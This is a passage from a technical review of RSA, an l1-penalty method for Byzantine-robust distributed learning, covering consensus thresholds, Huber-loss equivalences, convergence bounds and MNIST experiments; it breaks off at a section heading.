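For the other lp penalties, Li and colleagues replace the largest coordinate of each gradient with the gradient's dual norm. The threshold for the l2 penalty is the length of the longest gradient, and for the l-infinity penalty it is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's coordinates. If all 7,840 coordinates of a gradient were equal to 0.01, the l1 version would need λ = 0.01, the l2 version about 0.89 and the l-infinity version 78.4. This is why Li and colleagues used such different weights for the three norms. For the l-infinity version, they deliberately chose a λ too small for consensus, because a large λ would have caused a large error under attack.

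### What the threshold measures

The threshold λ0 depends on how strongly the regular workers disagree at the best common model. If they all draw from one distribution, they share one expected loss f, and r∇f(x*) must cancel ∇f0(x*). λ0 is then the largest entry of ∇f0(x*) divided by r, which is zero if there is no f0.

In Li and colleagues' MNIST tests, f0 is 0.005‖x‖², so each entry of its gradient is 0.01 times the corresponding weight of the classifier. With twelve regular workers and evenly distributed data, the classifier would need a weight of 84 for λ0 to reach 0.07, the value they used for λ. Random differences between the workers' samples raise λ0 somewhat, but λ was probably still above it in that test.

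On heterogeneous data the threshold can be much larger. In the example where two workers hold all the sevens, suppose a pixel has the value 1 in every seven. If the target model gives the correct digit an average probability of 0.8 on these images, each of the two workers' losses has a slope of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in the weight that links the pixel to "seven", so the threshold is at least 0.2. It would be smaller if the model gave the correct digit a higher probability, and zero if x* minimised every worker's loss, so λ0 can be small even when the workers' datasets are very different, as long as one model fits them all.

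A single worker with a steep slope in one coordinate can set λ0 for the whole system. The same λ applies to every worker and coordinate, so raising it to match that slope also raises the limit on an attacker's influence in the other 7,839 coordinates.

### The loss that the master faces

To see what happens below the threshold, hold x0 fixed and let each regular worker choose its best local model. The cost that worker i then contributes is a function of x0 alone:

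φi(x0) = the minimum over xi of [ fi(xi) + λ‖xi − x0‖₁ ].

The master's share of the penalised problem is to minimise f0(x0) + φ1(x0) + … + φr(x0).

With one parameter, φi is the original loss fi with its slope limited to the range from −λ to λ. Where the slope of fi is within this range, the worker does best to match the master, so the penalty is zero and φi has the same slope as fi. Where fi is steeper, the worker moves its copy downhill from x0 until the slope of its loss has fallen to λ in size. If the master moves further away, the worker's loss no longer changes, and φi rises by λ per unit of distance. *Hessian valuations* (2017) describes the result of limiting the slope this way, called Lipschitz regularisation, as the largest convex function that lies below the original one and obeys a given limit on its slope.

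With several parameters, each coordinate of φi's slope still lies between −λ and λ. But clipping each coordinate of ∇fi(x0) to this range does not usually give φi's slope, because moving one coordinate of xi can change fi's slopes in the others.

For the squared loss fi(x) = (x − a)²/2, the result is

φi(x0) = (x0 − a)²/2 if |x0 − a| ≤ λ, and λ|x0 − a| − λ²/2 otherwise.

This is the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. *Sparse Regularization via Convex Analysis* (2018) states the same identity for λ = 1. The Huber loss is quadratic near a and linear further out. A worker whose minimiser a is within λ of the master therefore pulls the master in proportion to the distance between them, as in a mean. A worker further away pulls with constant strength λ, as in a median. Lowering λ moves more workers into the second group, and the minority with unusual data usually loses influence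 first.

### Four workers and one attacker

Four regular workers have losses (x − a)²/2 with a = 0, 1, 2 and 5, and there is no f0. The target is the mean, x* = 2. The slopes of the losses at x* are 2, 1, 0 and −3. The largest absolute slope is 3, so λ0 = 3.

The example has no f0, so it does not meet Theorem 1's assumption that f0 is strongly convex. The solution is still unique for λ ≥ 3, because the workers' strictly convex losses determine their local models, and the penalty then determines the master's model x0. For λ < 0.5 the solution is not unique, because any x0 between 1 + λ and 2 − λ minimizes the objective.

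The master settles where the four limited slopes add up to zero. For λ = 1, that point is 1.5, where the slopes are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −3.5 before the limit and 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 after.

A fifth, Byzantine worker joins the four regular ones. If it always reports a value far above the master's, it pulls the master upwards with constant strength λ, and the master settles where the regular workers' slopes add up to λ. If it always reports a value far below, the slopes must add up to −λ. The table gives the master's position in both cases, with the regular workers' limited slopes in brackets.

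| λ | No attack | Attacker pushes up | Attacker pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) | 2 (1, 1, 0, −1) | 1 (1, 0, −1, −1) |
| 2 | 1.67 (1.67, 0.67, −0.33, −2) | 2.5 (2, 1.5, 0.5, −2) | 1 (1, 0, −1, −2) |
| 3 | 2 (2, 1, 0, −3) | 2.75 (2.75, 1.75, 0.75, −2.25) | 1 (1, 0, −1, −3) |
| 20 | 2 (2, 1, 0, −3) | 7 (7, 6, 5, 2) | −3 (−3, −4, −5, −8) |

Without an attack, the bias comes from the worker at 5. For λ = 2, it pulls the master with strength 2 instead of 3.33, its distance from the master, so the master ends up a third of a unit too low. The worker's local model stays at 3. Between λ = 1.5 and λ = 3, the master's position is 1 + λ/3, which rises linearly and reaches the target at the threshold, λ = 3. Zhou and Lange show that solutions of quadratic problems move along such straight segments as the penalty constant grows, and they give an algorithm that computes the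 whole path.

The upward attack at λ = 1 lands exactly on the target, but only because the attacker's push happens to cancel the bias.

The downward attack gives 1 for every λ up to 4. The attacker and the worker at 5 pull equally hard in opposite directions and cancel each other, which leaves the mean of 0, 1 and 2. In this example, lowering λ below 4 therefore does not reduce the effect of the worse of the two attacks.

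When λ is 4 or more, no regular worker reaches the limit, and the attacker can shift the master by λ/4 in either direction. For losses of this form, the shift is λq/r whenever no regular worker reaches the limit. The regular workers' own minimisers all lie between 0 and 5. The master stays within that range for λ up to 8, but at λ = 20 it ends up outside.

The example also shows that Theorem 1 does not guarantee consensus during an attack. When λ equals the threshold of 3, the downward attack holds the master at 1, while the local model of the worker at 5 settles at 2. Under this attack, the workers agree only when λ is at least 4.

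With no attack, a squared penalty instead of the l1 penalty would put the master at 2 for any ρ, because the four losses have the same curvature. The worker at 5 would still keep its model 3/(1 + ρ) away from the master's, which is 0.75 for ρ = 3 and 0.1 for ρ = 29. With a squared penalty, an attacker could move the master as far as it liked.

### Centred clipping and its bias

Other methods apply the Huber loss to gradients. In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023), the master combines the workers' gradients by minimising the sum of their Huber losses. The paper presents this as a compromise between the robustness of absolute distances and the statistical accuracy of squared distances.

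In centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021, the master starts from a guess v, shortens any difference between a message and v that is longer than τ to length τ, and moves v by the average of the resulting differences. It can repeat this several times. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that these moves are gradient steps on the Huber loss. A very large τ gives the plain mean, while a τ close to zero leaves v near the starting guess.

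Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that centred clipping and Huber aggregation are equivalent and calculate their error. Let δ = q/m be the share of Byzantine workers and V the average squared distance of the regular messages from their mean. If δ is small enough, the squared distance between the result and that mean is

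δΔ² / (1 − (1 + Δ²)δ) × V.

Here Δ measures how much the attackers agree on a direction. It is 1 if they all push the same way and 0 if their pushes cancel. If the pushes don't cancel and the regular messages differ, the error is positive even for a small share of attackers, and it grows with both δ and V.

We can check the formula against the four workers. With one attacker, δ = 0.2 and Δ = 1, so the factor is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The values 0, 1, 2 and 5 have mean 2, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, so V = 3.5. The predicted shift is the square root of 3.5/3, or 1.08. The method's own rule for the threshold gives τ = 4.32, and RSA with λ = 4.32 also shifts by λ/4 = 1.08.

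For squared losses with one parameter, RSA's master has the same bias as a Huber aggregator that receives the workers' own minimisers as messages.

Other parts of the analysis apply less directly. Wang and colleagues combine fresh gradients in every round, so each step of the shared model contains a new error, and they argue that these errors build up. In RSA, the attacker instead shifts the point to which the local models and the master's model converge. Centred clipping limits the length of a whole vector, as RSA's l2 version does, while the l1 version limits each coordinate. τ also changes during training with the spread of the messages, whereas λ is fixed in advance.

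Wang and colleagues propose making the Huber loss constant beyond τ instead of linear, so that messages further away have no pull. They tested this on MNIST with twenty workers, five of them Byzantine, and half of the data sorted by label. When the attackers reversed their gradients, Huber aggregation fell to 9.8 per cent accuracy, about the rate of guessing, while the new rule reached 95.8 per cent. The constant pull of distant messages cannot fully explain Huber's failure, because such messages also pull on the coordinate-wise median with constant strength, and it reached 93.6 per cent in the same test. Under another attack, Huber's accuracy rose from 32 to 81 per cent as the number of attackers grew from five to seven, but the result for five attackers varied widely between runs, and the attack vectors became shorter as attackers were added.

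An attacker that stays close can still bias a rule that ignores distant messages. Suppose the master starts at 2 with τ = 4.32 and the attacker sends 6.3. The message is within τ of the starting value, so the rule averages all five values and returns 2.86. When all attackers push in the same direction, the factor in the error formula is δ/(1 − 2δ), or q/(m − 2q). This is also the lower limit on κ that Ruan and colleagues give for every robust rule. Wang and colleagues prove the same constant κ for their own rule as for Huber aggregation.

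### Choosing λ

How much the choice of λ hurts training depends on the data. If all four workers had their minimum at 2, the threshold would be zero, and λ = 0.1 would limit the attacker to a shift of 0.025. Such a small λ slows training, because the master can move by at most αλm per round, but it does not bias the result.

If the minimisers are instead ten times as far apart, at 0, 10, 20 and 50, the target is 20 and the threshold rises to 30. With λ still at 3, the master settles between 13 and 17 without any attack. With λ = 30, it reaches 20 when nobody attacks, but one attacker can move it to 27.5 or 10. When data differ greatly between workers, the operator has to choose between a small λ, which biases the result against regular workers with unusual data, and a large λ, which gives an attacker more influence.

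Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below λ0, which reduces the damage from attacks but slightly weakens consensus. The error floor in their convergence bound grows with λ², so choosing λ 10 per cent below the threshold lowers it by 19 per cent. However, the bound then gains a term for the distance between the penalised solution and the target, and they give no formula for this distance. In the four-worker example, λ = 2.7 puts the master at 1.9 without an attack. The upward attack moves it to 2.675 instead of 2.75, and the downward attack still moves it to 1, so the lower λ helps very little in this example.

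Following it is difficult because λ0 depends on the regular workers' gradients at x*, which training is supposed to find. Asking the workers for their largest slopes near the end of training would not help, because one Byzantine worker could report a false value such as 1000. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* notes that the threshold in centred clipping's original guarantee also depends on a quantity the master cannot compute, the variance of the honest messages.

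Wang and colleagues estimate the spread of the messages from the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. A minority of workers has little influence on this number, whether they are attackers or honest. For the pixel that occurs only in sevens, eighteen of the twenty slopes are zero before training, so the median absolute deviation is also zero. An estimate of λ0 based on it would not account for the workers that determine the threshold.

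Ben-Ameur and colleagues note that if the data lie in a known interval, a cautious operator can instead find an upper bound on the critical value and choose λ above that bound. In softmax regression with pixel values between 0 and 1, every slope lies between −1 and 1, so λ = 1 is always large enough. If the critical value is 0.2, however, this choice makes every attacker's push five times as strong as consensus requires.

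Li and colleagues set λ separately for each test. They used 0.5 when each pair of workers held data for a single digit and between 0.01 and 0.1 when the data were evenly distributed. For one attack, they lowered it from 0.07 to 0.01 when the number of Byzantine workers rose from four to eight. Outside an experiment, an operator must choose λ without knowing how many workers will attack or how.

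## Convergence under attack

Theorem 1 describes the solution of the penalised problem for the master and the regular workers alone. During training, the Byzantine workers also send messages in every round and can keep the master from reaching that solution. Li and colleagues therefore prove three more theorems about how close RSA gets. By their summary, RSA under attack converges at the same rate as SGD without attackers, to a near-optimal solution whose error depends on the number of Byzantine workers. The weakness of this result is the size of that error.

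### The assumptions

The theorems rest on three assumptions, all standard in the analysis of stochastic gradient methods:

- **Strong convexity.** The master's term f0 is strongly convex with constant μ0, and the expected loss fi of each regular worker with constant μi. The further a model is from the solution, the harder its gradient then pulls it back.
- **Lipschitz gradients.** The gradients of f0 and fi are Lipschitz continuous with constants L0 and Li. This keeps a sufficiently small step from overshooting.
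- **Bounded sampling variance.** Each worker draws new, independent samples from its own distribution in every round, and the mean squared distance between gi and the true gradient is at most σi². Shrinking step sizes can then average the noise out.

Nothing in the list limits how different the workers' data are, how many workers are Byzantine or what they send.

### What one round does to the error

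Let X stand for all r + 1 models of the master and the regular workers, written as one long vector, and X̂ for the solution of the penalised problem, with parts x̂0 and x̂i. If λ is at least the consensus threshold λ0, every part of X̂ equals x*. Let D be the expected squared distance between X and X̂. The core of the proof is an inequality for a single round:

new D ≤ (1 − ηα) D + α²Δ0 + αΔ2

The factor 1 − ηα reflects the progress made by the gradients. Δ0 contains the errors from batch noise and the fixed size of the signs, and Δ2 is the attackers' contribution.

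For a regular worker, write vi = gi + λ sign(xi − x0) for the direction of its update. Expanding the square gives

‖new xi − x̂i‖² = ‖xi − x̂i‖² − 2α⟨vi, xi − x̂i⟩ + α²‖vi‖².

At the solution, the worker's slope and its penalty cancel exactly. Li and colleagues subtract this zero from vi, which leaves a difference of gradients and a difference of penalty terms. A textbook inequality for functions that are strongly convex and have Lipschitz gradients bounds the first of these:

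⟨∇fi(xi) − ∇fi(x̂i), xi − x̂i⟩ ≥ [ μiLi‖xi − x̂i‖² + ‖∇fi(xi) − ∇fi(x̂i)‖² ] / (μi + Li).

The first term on the right shrinks the distance. The second offsets the part of ‖vi‖² that grows with the gradient, if α is at most 1/(2(μi + Li)). The remainder of α²‖vi‖² is α²(16λ²d + 2σi²). The 16λ²d arises because two subgradients of the l1 norm can differ by up to 2 in each of the d coordinates.

The same steps work for the master, with f0 in place of fi.

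The remaining terms are the regular workers' penalties, which can move a single model away from the solution. Suppose the solution is 0 for everyone, a worker is at 1 and the master is at 2. The penalty pulls the worker towards 2, away from the solution, and the master towards 1. For a small step, the worker's squared distance from the solution grows by 2αλ while the master's falls by 4αλ, so the total squared distance falls.

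This holds in general. The sum of the l1 distances between the master and the regular workers is a convex function of X, and the subgradients of any convex function satisfy

⟨subgradient at X − subgradient at X̂, X − X̂⟩ ≥ 0.

In one dimension, this means that the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. The sum of the penalty terms over all r + 1 models therefore never increases D to first order in α, so the proof drops it.

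No such argument covers the Byzantine workers. Let b be the sum of their q sign vectors, for which ‖b‖² ≤ q²d. Their messages can add up to 2αλ‖b‖‖x0 − x̂0‖ to the master's squared distance, which grows with the distance itself. Li and colleagues split this product with an elementary inequality, valid for any ε > 0:

2λ‖b‖‖x0 − x̂0‖ ≤ ε‖x0 − x̂0‖² + λ²q²d/ε.

The first part uses up some of the pull that f0 exerts on the master. The second part is a constant:

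Δ2 = λ²q²d/ε.

The contraction constant η is the smallest of 2μ0L0/(μ0 + L0) − ε and the workers' values 2μiLi/(μi + Li). Here ε is the part of f0's contribution to convergence that offsets the attackers' influence, so it must be less than the full contribution, 2μ0L0/(μ0 + L0). A smaller ε can make η larger, but it also makes Δ2 larger.

The other constant, in full, is

Δ0 = 16λ²rd + 16λ²r²d + 2λ²q²d + 2 × (the sum of σi² over the regular workers).

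Most of Δ0 usually comes from the regular workers. With twelve regular and eight Byzantine workers, 7,840 weights and λ = 0.07, the first three terms add up to about 100,800, and the attackers account for 5 per cent of that. The term with r² reflects oscillation around consensus. Because of this oscillation, RSA needs shrinking steps to converge exactly, even if every worker computes its gradient on all its data and nobody attacks.

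### Down to a floor at the rate of SGD

In the one-round inequality, Δ0 carries a factor α² and Δ2 only a factor α. The progress ηαD is also proportional to α. Shrinking the step size therefore makes the Δ0 term negligible, but it weakens the attackers and the gradients equally. With a constant step size, the right-hand side stops falling at

D = (αΔ0 + Δ2)/η,

and Δ2/η remains however small α is. This is the error floor.

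Theorem 2 turns the inequality into a statement about whole training runs. The step size starts at a constant αmax, the smallest of the values 1/(2(μi + Li)) and 1/(2(μ0 + L0)), and switches to A/(k + 1) in round k0, when that becomes the smaller of the two. The constant A must exceed 1/η. During the first phase

D after k + 1 rounds ≤ (1 − ηαmax)^k × (D at the start) + (αmaxΔ0 + Δ2)/η,

so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round towards a fairly high plateau. From round k0 on,

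D after k + 1 rounds ≤ Δ1/(k + 1) + AΔ2,

where Δ1 is the larger of A²Δ0/(ηA − 1) and (k0 + 1)Dk0 + A²Δ0/(k0 + 1), and Dk0 is the error at the switch. The proof is by induction: if the bound holds in one round, the one-round inequality gives it for the next. Choosing A only just above 1/η brings the floor close to Δ2/η, but Δ1 then becomes very large and the floor takes longer to reach.

Attack-free SGD on a strongly convex loss also has a squared error of order 1/k, so the two rates agree until about round Δ1/(AΔ2). By then, the shrinking term in RSA's bound has fallen to the level of the floor, and further training hardly improves the guarantee. With q = 0 there is no floor, and RSA converges to the penalised solution.

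The floor is proportional to λ², q² and d. Since D is a squared distance, the guaranteed distance is proportional to λ, q and √d. Doubling the number of attackers, q, from four to eight doubles this distance and quadruples its square. This explains why Li and colleagues call the gap quadratic in q after one theorem and proportional to q after the next.

For the usual regulariser f0(x) = (μ0/2)‖x‖², L0 equals μ0, and the limit on ε is μ0. If the workers' losses are curved enough for f0 to determine η, the best choice is ε = μ0/2, which puts the floor for the distance at

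2λq√d/μ0.

A balance of forces gives nearly the same expression. Together, the attackers push the master with a strength of at most λq√d, and f0 pulls it back with a strength of μ0 times its distance from the solution. If nothing else acted on the master, it would stop at most λq√d/μ0 from the solution, half the value in the bound.

Theorem 3 translates this into a distance from the target x*. For λ ≥ λ0 the bound is unchanged, because the penalised solution and the target coincide. For smaller λ it becomes

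2Δ1/(k + 1) + 2AΔ2 + 2Δ3,

where Δ3 is an upper limit on the squared distance between the penalised solution and the target. The factors of 2 come from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². They partly undermine the advice to choose λ slightly below λ0. For a λ 10 per cent below the threshold, the doubled term 2AΔ2 is still 62 per cent larger than AΔ2 at the threshold. The stated floor only falls if λ is at least 29 per cent below λ0 and Δ3 is small. A less crude inequality would avoid most of the doubling, so this is a weakness of the theorem more than of the advice.

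### The step size used in the experiments

Li and colleagues did not use the 1/k schedule in their tests because its performance depends heavily on its initial value. For example, gradient descent on 0.005x² with step size 1/k multiplies x by 1 − 0.01/k in round k, so after a million rounds x is still at 87 per cent of its starting value. Theorem 2 excludes this choice by requiring A > 1/η, and 1/η is more than 100 for a regulariser with μ0 = 0.01. In practice, however, an operator seldom knows η.

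Theorem 4 covers the schedule they did use, in which α shrinks like 1/√k. Its leading constant can be any positive number, although the theorem again caps the early steps. Write h for the penalised objective and X̄ for the average of all the models so far, weighted by step size. Then

expected h(X̄) − h(X̂) ≤ [ D at the start + Δ0 × (sum of α²) ] / [ 2 × (sum of α) ] + Δ2/2.

The fraction shrinks like log k/√k. The constants Δ0 and Δ2 are the same as before, except that ε must now be below μ0.

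The proof differs from the previous one mainly in how it uses convexity. Strong convexity gives ⟨∇fi(xi), xi − x̂i⟩ ≥ fi(xi) − fi(x̂i) + (μi/2)‖xi − x̂i‖², so each round's progress now includes the amount by which the objective exceeds its minimum. Adding the inequalities for all rounds cancels the distance terms between consecutive rounds, except for the first and the last. This leaves an average of the objective over the rounds, and by convexity the objective at the average model is no higher.

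The result is weaker than Theorem 2 in two ways. It bounds the objective instead of the distance, and it applies to the averaged model, whereas Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the latest x0.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Li and colleagues report all the settings needed to evaluate the floor in Theorem 4, but not its value. The following figures are a separate calculation from those settings. Their regulariser is f0(x) = (0.01/2)‖x‖², so μ0 = 0.01 and ε must be below 0.01. The floor Δ2/2 is therefore larger than

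λ²q²d / (2 × 0.01).

A model with all weights at zero is a natural comparison. It gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so every worker's loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, and both f0 and the penalty are zero. The objective is then about 2.3r, and since it cannot be negative, the untrained model is already within about 2.3r of the minimum.

| Test | λ | q | r | Floor is above | Objective of the untrained model |
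|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed data, all entries 100 | 0.07 | 4 | 16 | 30,700 | 37 |
| Evenly distributed data, all entries 100 | 0.07 | 8 | 12 | 122,900 | 28 |
| Evenly distributed data, models reversed and enlarged | 0.01 | 8 | 12 | 2,500 | 28 |
| One digit per pair of workers | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 1,568,000 | 37 |
| One digit per pair of workers | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 6,272,000 | 28 |

In every row, the untrained model already satisfies the guarantee by a wide margin. For λ = 0.07 and eight attackers, the permitted error is more than 4,000 times the error before training. The floor would drop below 28 only if λ were about 0.001 or f0 were about 4,450 times as strong. An f0 that strong would hold all the weights close to zero.

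The l2 version does better with the sharper limit from the dual norm, which replaces q²d with q². With λ = 1.2 and eight attackers, its floor is then about 4,600, still far above 28.

Theorem 2 looks no better, since for λ = 0.07 and q = 8 the distance 2λq√d/μ0 is about 9,900, or 112 per weight if the error is spread evenly. By comparison, the limit calculated earlier for the attackers' direct pushes in the test was 0.078 per weight.

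The two figures differ so much because they apply to different lengths of training. The step sizes in the test add up to only 0.14. They would have to add up to about 1/μ0 = 100 for the balance between the attackers and f0 to develop, and that would take some 2.5 billion rounds with the same schedule. The test is therefore weak evidence about the floor, and RSA's good accuracy in it is due more to the cap of αλ on each worker's influence per round.

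### Why the floor is so high

The proof does not use the regular workers' help against the attackers. f0 is the only loss that depends directly on x0. The workers' losses affect the master through the penalty, and the proof drops the regular penalty terms after showing that they do not worsen the bound. This leaves only the strong convexity of f0 to counter the attackers.

The convergence theorems never compare q, the number of Byzantine workers, with r, the number of regular ones. They hold even for one regular worker and nineteen Byzantine ones, when the attackers control the master's direction, because the error floor is high enough to include the point where the regularizer f0 finally stops the master. Robust rules for aggregating gradients need a majority of regular workers for any guarantee. RSA's theorems lack this condition because their bound is too loose to distinguish a regular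 majority from a Byzantine one, so its absence doesn't show that RSA is more robust.

Second, the theorems do not apply if f0 = 0, because no value of ε is then permitted. As μ0 approaches zero, the floor grows without limit. Even so, an attack can do little harm without f0. In the earlier example of four workers with losses (x − a)²/2 and no regulariser, one attacker could shift the master by only λ/4 once λ was large enough.

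Adding f0(x) = 0.005x² makes that example satisfy all three assumptions, so its actual error can be compared with the bound in Theorem 2. With λ = 4, which is above the threshold of about 3, and an attacker that always pushes upwards, the master settles at 2.99 instead of 1.995, and the four local models move with it. The distance between X and X̂ is therefore about 2.2 (√5 times the shift of about one unit), while Theorem 2 guarantees a bound no tighter than 800.

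The example can also show which parts of the bound are right. Attackers who always push every coordinate upwards have exactly the same effect as subtracting λq times the sum of the coordinates of x0 from f0(x0). This term is linear, so it changes neither μ0 nor L0, and Theorem 2 for q = 0 applies to the altered problem. RSA therefore converges to the altered problem's solution with no error floor.

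With losses of the form ½‖xi − ai‖² and a λ large enough for consensus, that solution lies λq/(r + μ0) away from the original one in every coordinate. The master's distance from the solution is therefore

λq√d/(r + μ0).

So no better proof could remove the growth with λ, q and √d for all losses that meet the assumptions. The bound is loose in its constant, which is 2/μ0 instead of 1/(r + μ0). With r = 12 and μ0 = 0.01, the first is about 2,400 times the second. A sharper theorem would have to keep the penalty terms that connect the master to the workers' losses.

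Ruan and colleagues use a similar device for their lower bound on gradient aggregation. They construct a rule that passes the robustness test with constant κ but whose average output is the gradient of a different function. SGD with this rule behaves like ordinary SGD on that function and converges to its minimiser instead of the correct one. The displacement is proportional to √κ and to the batch noise, and heterogeneity amplifies it. In the RSA example, the displacement is the same with or without batch noise, because the attackers' push has the same size however much the regular messages vary.

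### Softmax regression does not meet the assumptions

Li and colleagues say that their assumptions hold for least squares and logistic regression with an l2 regulariser. In their own test, however, the only regulariser they name is f0, which belongs to the master. The workers' softmax losses are convex but not strongly convex.

Adding the same number to the ten weights of a pixel changes all ten scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along at least 784 directions. A worker's loss also doesn't depend on the weights of any pixel that is blank in all of that worker's images, such as one in a corner.

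Even where the loss curves, the curvature can be arbitrarily small. With two classes, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This product is about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A worker that holds only images of sevens can keep reducing its loss by raising the score for "seven", so its loss has no minimiser.

The constants μi are therefore zero. This makes η zero in Theorem 2. It also makes the largest permitted step size zero in Theorem 4, because early step sizes can be at most μi/(4Li²). Strictly speaking, neither theorem covers the experiments.

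One fix is to split the regulariser equally among the master and the twelve regular workers. This leaves the target x* unchanged and makes every loss strongly convex. But μ0 falls to a thirteenth of its value, and the floor for λ = 0.07 and eight attackers rises to about 1.6 million.

Theorem 4 can be repaired in a better way. Its proof uses the strong convexity of the workers' losses only to compensate for gradients that grow with distance. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, every partial derivative of a softmax loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so the gradients cannot grow in this way. Their maximum size can be included in Δ0, and the workers' losses then need only be convex. The attackers' term, Δ2, stays the same.

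### Losses that are not convex

Neural network losses are generally not even convex. Zhu and Ling prove a convergence theorem for nonconvex losses. They mainly study a private version of RSA in which workers randomise their signs, but setting the probability of a false sign to zero gives a result for exact sign messages.

The convergence results assume weak convexity, which means that adding (c/2)‖x‖² to a loss makes it convex for some constant c. The loss may curve downwards, but by no more than c. Any function with a Lipschitz continuous gradient satisfies this assumption. A sharp downward corner, such as the one in −|x|, violates it. Networks with the ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, can have such corners.

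The theorem also assumes that the expected squared length of every stochastic gradient is at most M², and that the same limit holds for the gradient of f0. A function that is strongly convex on the whole space breaks this condition, because its gradient grows without limit. The theorem is therefore not a simple generalisation of the earlier ones. The paper's own regulariser, 0.002‖x‖², meets the condition only while the master's weights stay within a fixed range.

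A measure of progress is harder to choose when the loss is nonconvex. Such a loss can have many local minima, so the distance to one solution is not a sensible criterion. The usual alternative is the length of the gradient, but the l1 penalty makes that unreliable. For example, |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.001, even though its minimum is at x = 0.

Zhu and Ling solve this with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective. For a constant C larger than c, the envelope of h at X is

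the minimum over Y of [ h(Y) + (C/2)‖Y − X‖² ].

The envelope at X is the minimum over Y of h(Y) plus a penalty on the squared distance between X and Y. The minimizing Y is called the proximal point of X. The gradient of the envelope equals C times the difference between X and its proximal point. If this gradient is small, X is close to its proximal point, where h has a subgradient that is no larger, so the proximal point is almost stationary. For example, the envelope of |x| is the Huber loss, whose slope at x = 0.001 is 0.001C for any C up to 1,000.

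Their theorem uses the constant step size α = 1/√T for a run of T rounds. The squared length of the envelope's gradient, averaged over all rounds, is in expectation at most

(a constant)/√T + an error floor.

For exact signs, the floor is of order λ²q². The full proof also contains the factor d. With the best choice of its free constants, the floor is

4λ²q²d × (C/(C − c))²,

or 16λ²q²d for C = 2c. The constant in front of 1/√T grows with M², with λ²d times the square of the total number of workers, and with the distance of the starting objective from its minimum.

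This floor does not contain μ0, so the theorem holds without a regulariser. The squared distance in the envelope supplies the curvature that previously had to come from f0. But the theorem does not establish where the models end up. It would still hold if they moved indefinitely along a gentle slope, as they can when attackers outnumber the regular workers.

The floor can be compared with the regular workers' combined penalty pull on the master, whose squared length is at most λ²r²d. A floor of 4λ²q²d or more is below this maximum only if r is larger than 2q. In the image-classification test with 18 regular and two Byzantine workers, λ = 0.002 and about 368,000 parameters, the floor is at least 23.6 and the maximum is 477. With twelve regular and eight Byzantine workers, the floor exceeds the maximum for any λ and d. The nonconvex theorem is thus useful when attackers are few, unlike Theorem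 4 in the tests above. Its usefulness in a given case also depends on the size of the gradients, and Zhu and Ling give no value for M.

A nearly stationary point of the penalised objective need not be a consensus, and the paper has no counterpart to Theorem 1, though a partial one is easy to derive. At a stationary point, the penalty must balance each partial derivative of a worker's loss. If λ is larger than all these derivatives in absolute value, at every point, this is possible only where xi equals x0, so every stationary point is a consensus. Adding up the conditions then shows that it is also a stationary point of the original problem. Such a λ is likely to be much larger than necessary, and the floor grows with λ².

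### Later analyses

Since 2019, researchers have extended the convergence theory of norm penalties mostly to other algorithms and networks. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) solves RSA's penalised problem with a different algorithm, whose error, like RSA's, depends on the number of Byzantine workers. The paper also criticises RSA because Byzantine workers can bias the learning considerably by modifying their messages only slightly.

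*Prox-DBRO-VR* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a norm penalty in a network without a master. With a constant step size, the error shrinks by a fixed factor per round, which is faster than 1/k, until the models are inside a ball around the solution. The method achieves this with variance reduction, which makes the batch noise fade during training. Like Theorem 2, the result puts no limit on the number of Byzantine agents, but it requires the reliable agents to form a connected network.

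The theory for networks without a master avoids one difficulty in RSA's theory. Every model that an attacker can push there also has its own loss, whose strong convexity can counteract the push, whereas only f0 can do so for RSA's master. *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still requires every reliable agent's loss to be strongly convex, in a form that can weight the coordinates differently. Its advance is to let the links between agents come and go at random, as long as the reliable agents are connected on average. It also gives sufficient conditions for these agents to reach consensus despite the attackers, a question that Theorem 1 leaves open.

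Research on majority voting over gradient signs has made progress on heterogeneous data without strong convexity. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) cites an earlier rate of order d^(3/8)/T^(1/8) for this setting and develops a version with momentum. At the earlier rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. The paper notes that bounded gradients are a standard assumption in this research, and Zhu and Ling assume them too. However, it minimises the average loss of all the nodes and includes no Byzantine workers.

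## What the experiments tested and found

The convergence bounds are too loose to predict how RSA performs in practice, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. In the 2019 tests, it performed about as well as the best robust gradient rules on evenly distributed data and better than them on heterogeneous data. However, the attacks were mild for a method that ignores message size, and RSA's settings varied with the attack.

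### The set-up of the 2019 tests

Li and colleagues ran 20 worker processes and one master process on a single computer. They trained softmax regression on MNIST, with each worker using a batch of 32 images per round. In most tests they split the 60,000 training images randomly and evenly, so each worker had 3,000. In the tests with attacks, four or eight of the workers were Byzantine. They measured accuracy as the share of the 10,000 test images that the master's model classified correctly.

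They compared the l1 version of RSA with five methods that combine gradients:

- **Ideal SGD** is distributed SGD without any attackers and serves as the reference.
- **Plain SGD** averages all the messages, including the Byzantine ones.
- **The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum** are the robust rules from 2017 and 2018. Krum received the true number of Byzantine workers.

The paper presents its results as curves of accuracy during training, so the comparisons below mostly rank the methods without giving the size of the gaps between them.

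Without attackers, RSA and the geometric median came close to ideal SGD, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median did clearly worse. Krum did worse because it uses only one worker's gradient per round, so each update is based on 32 images instead of 640. RSA uses a message from every worker, and its penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on evenly distributed data.

### Three attacks on evenly distributed data

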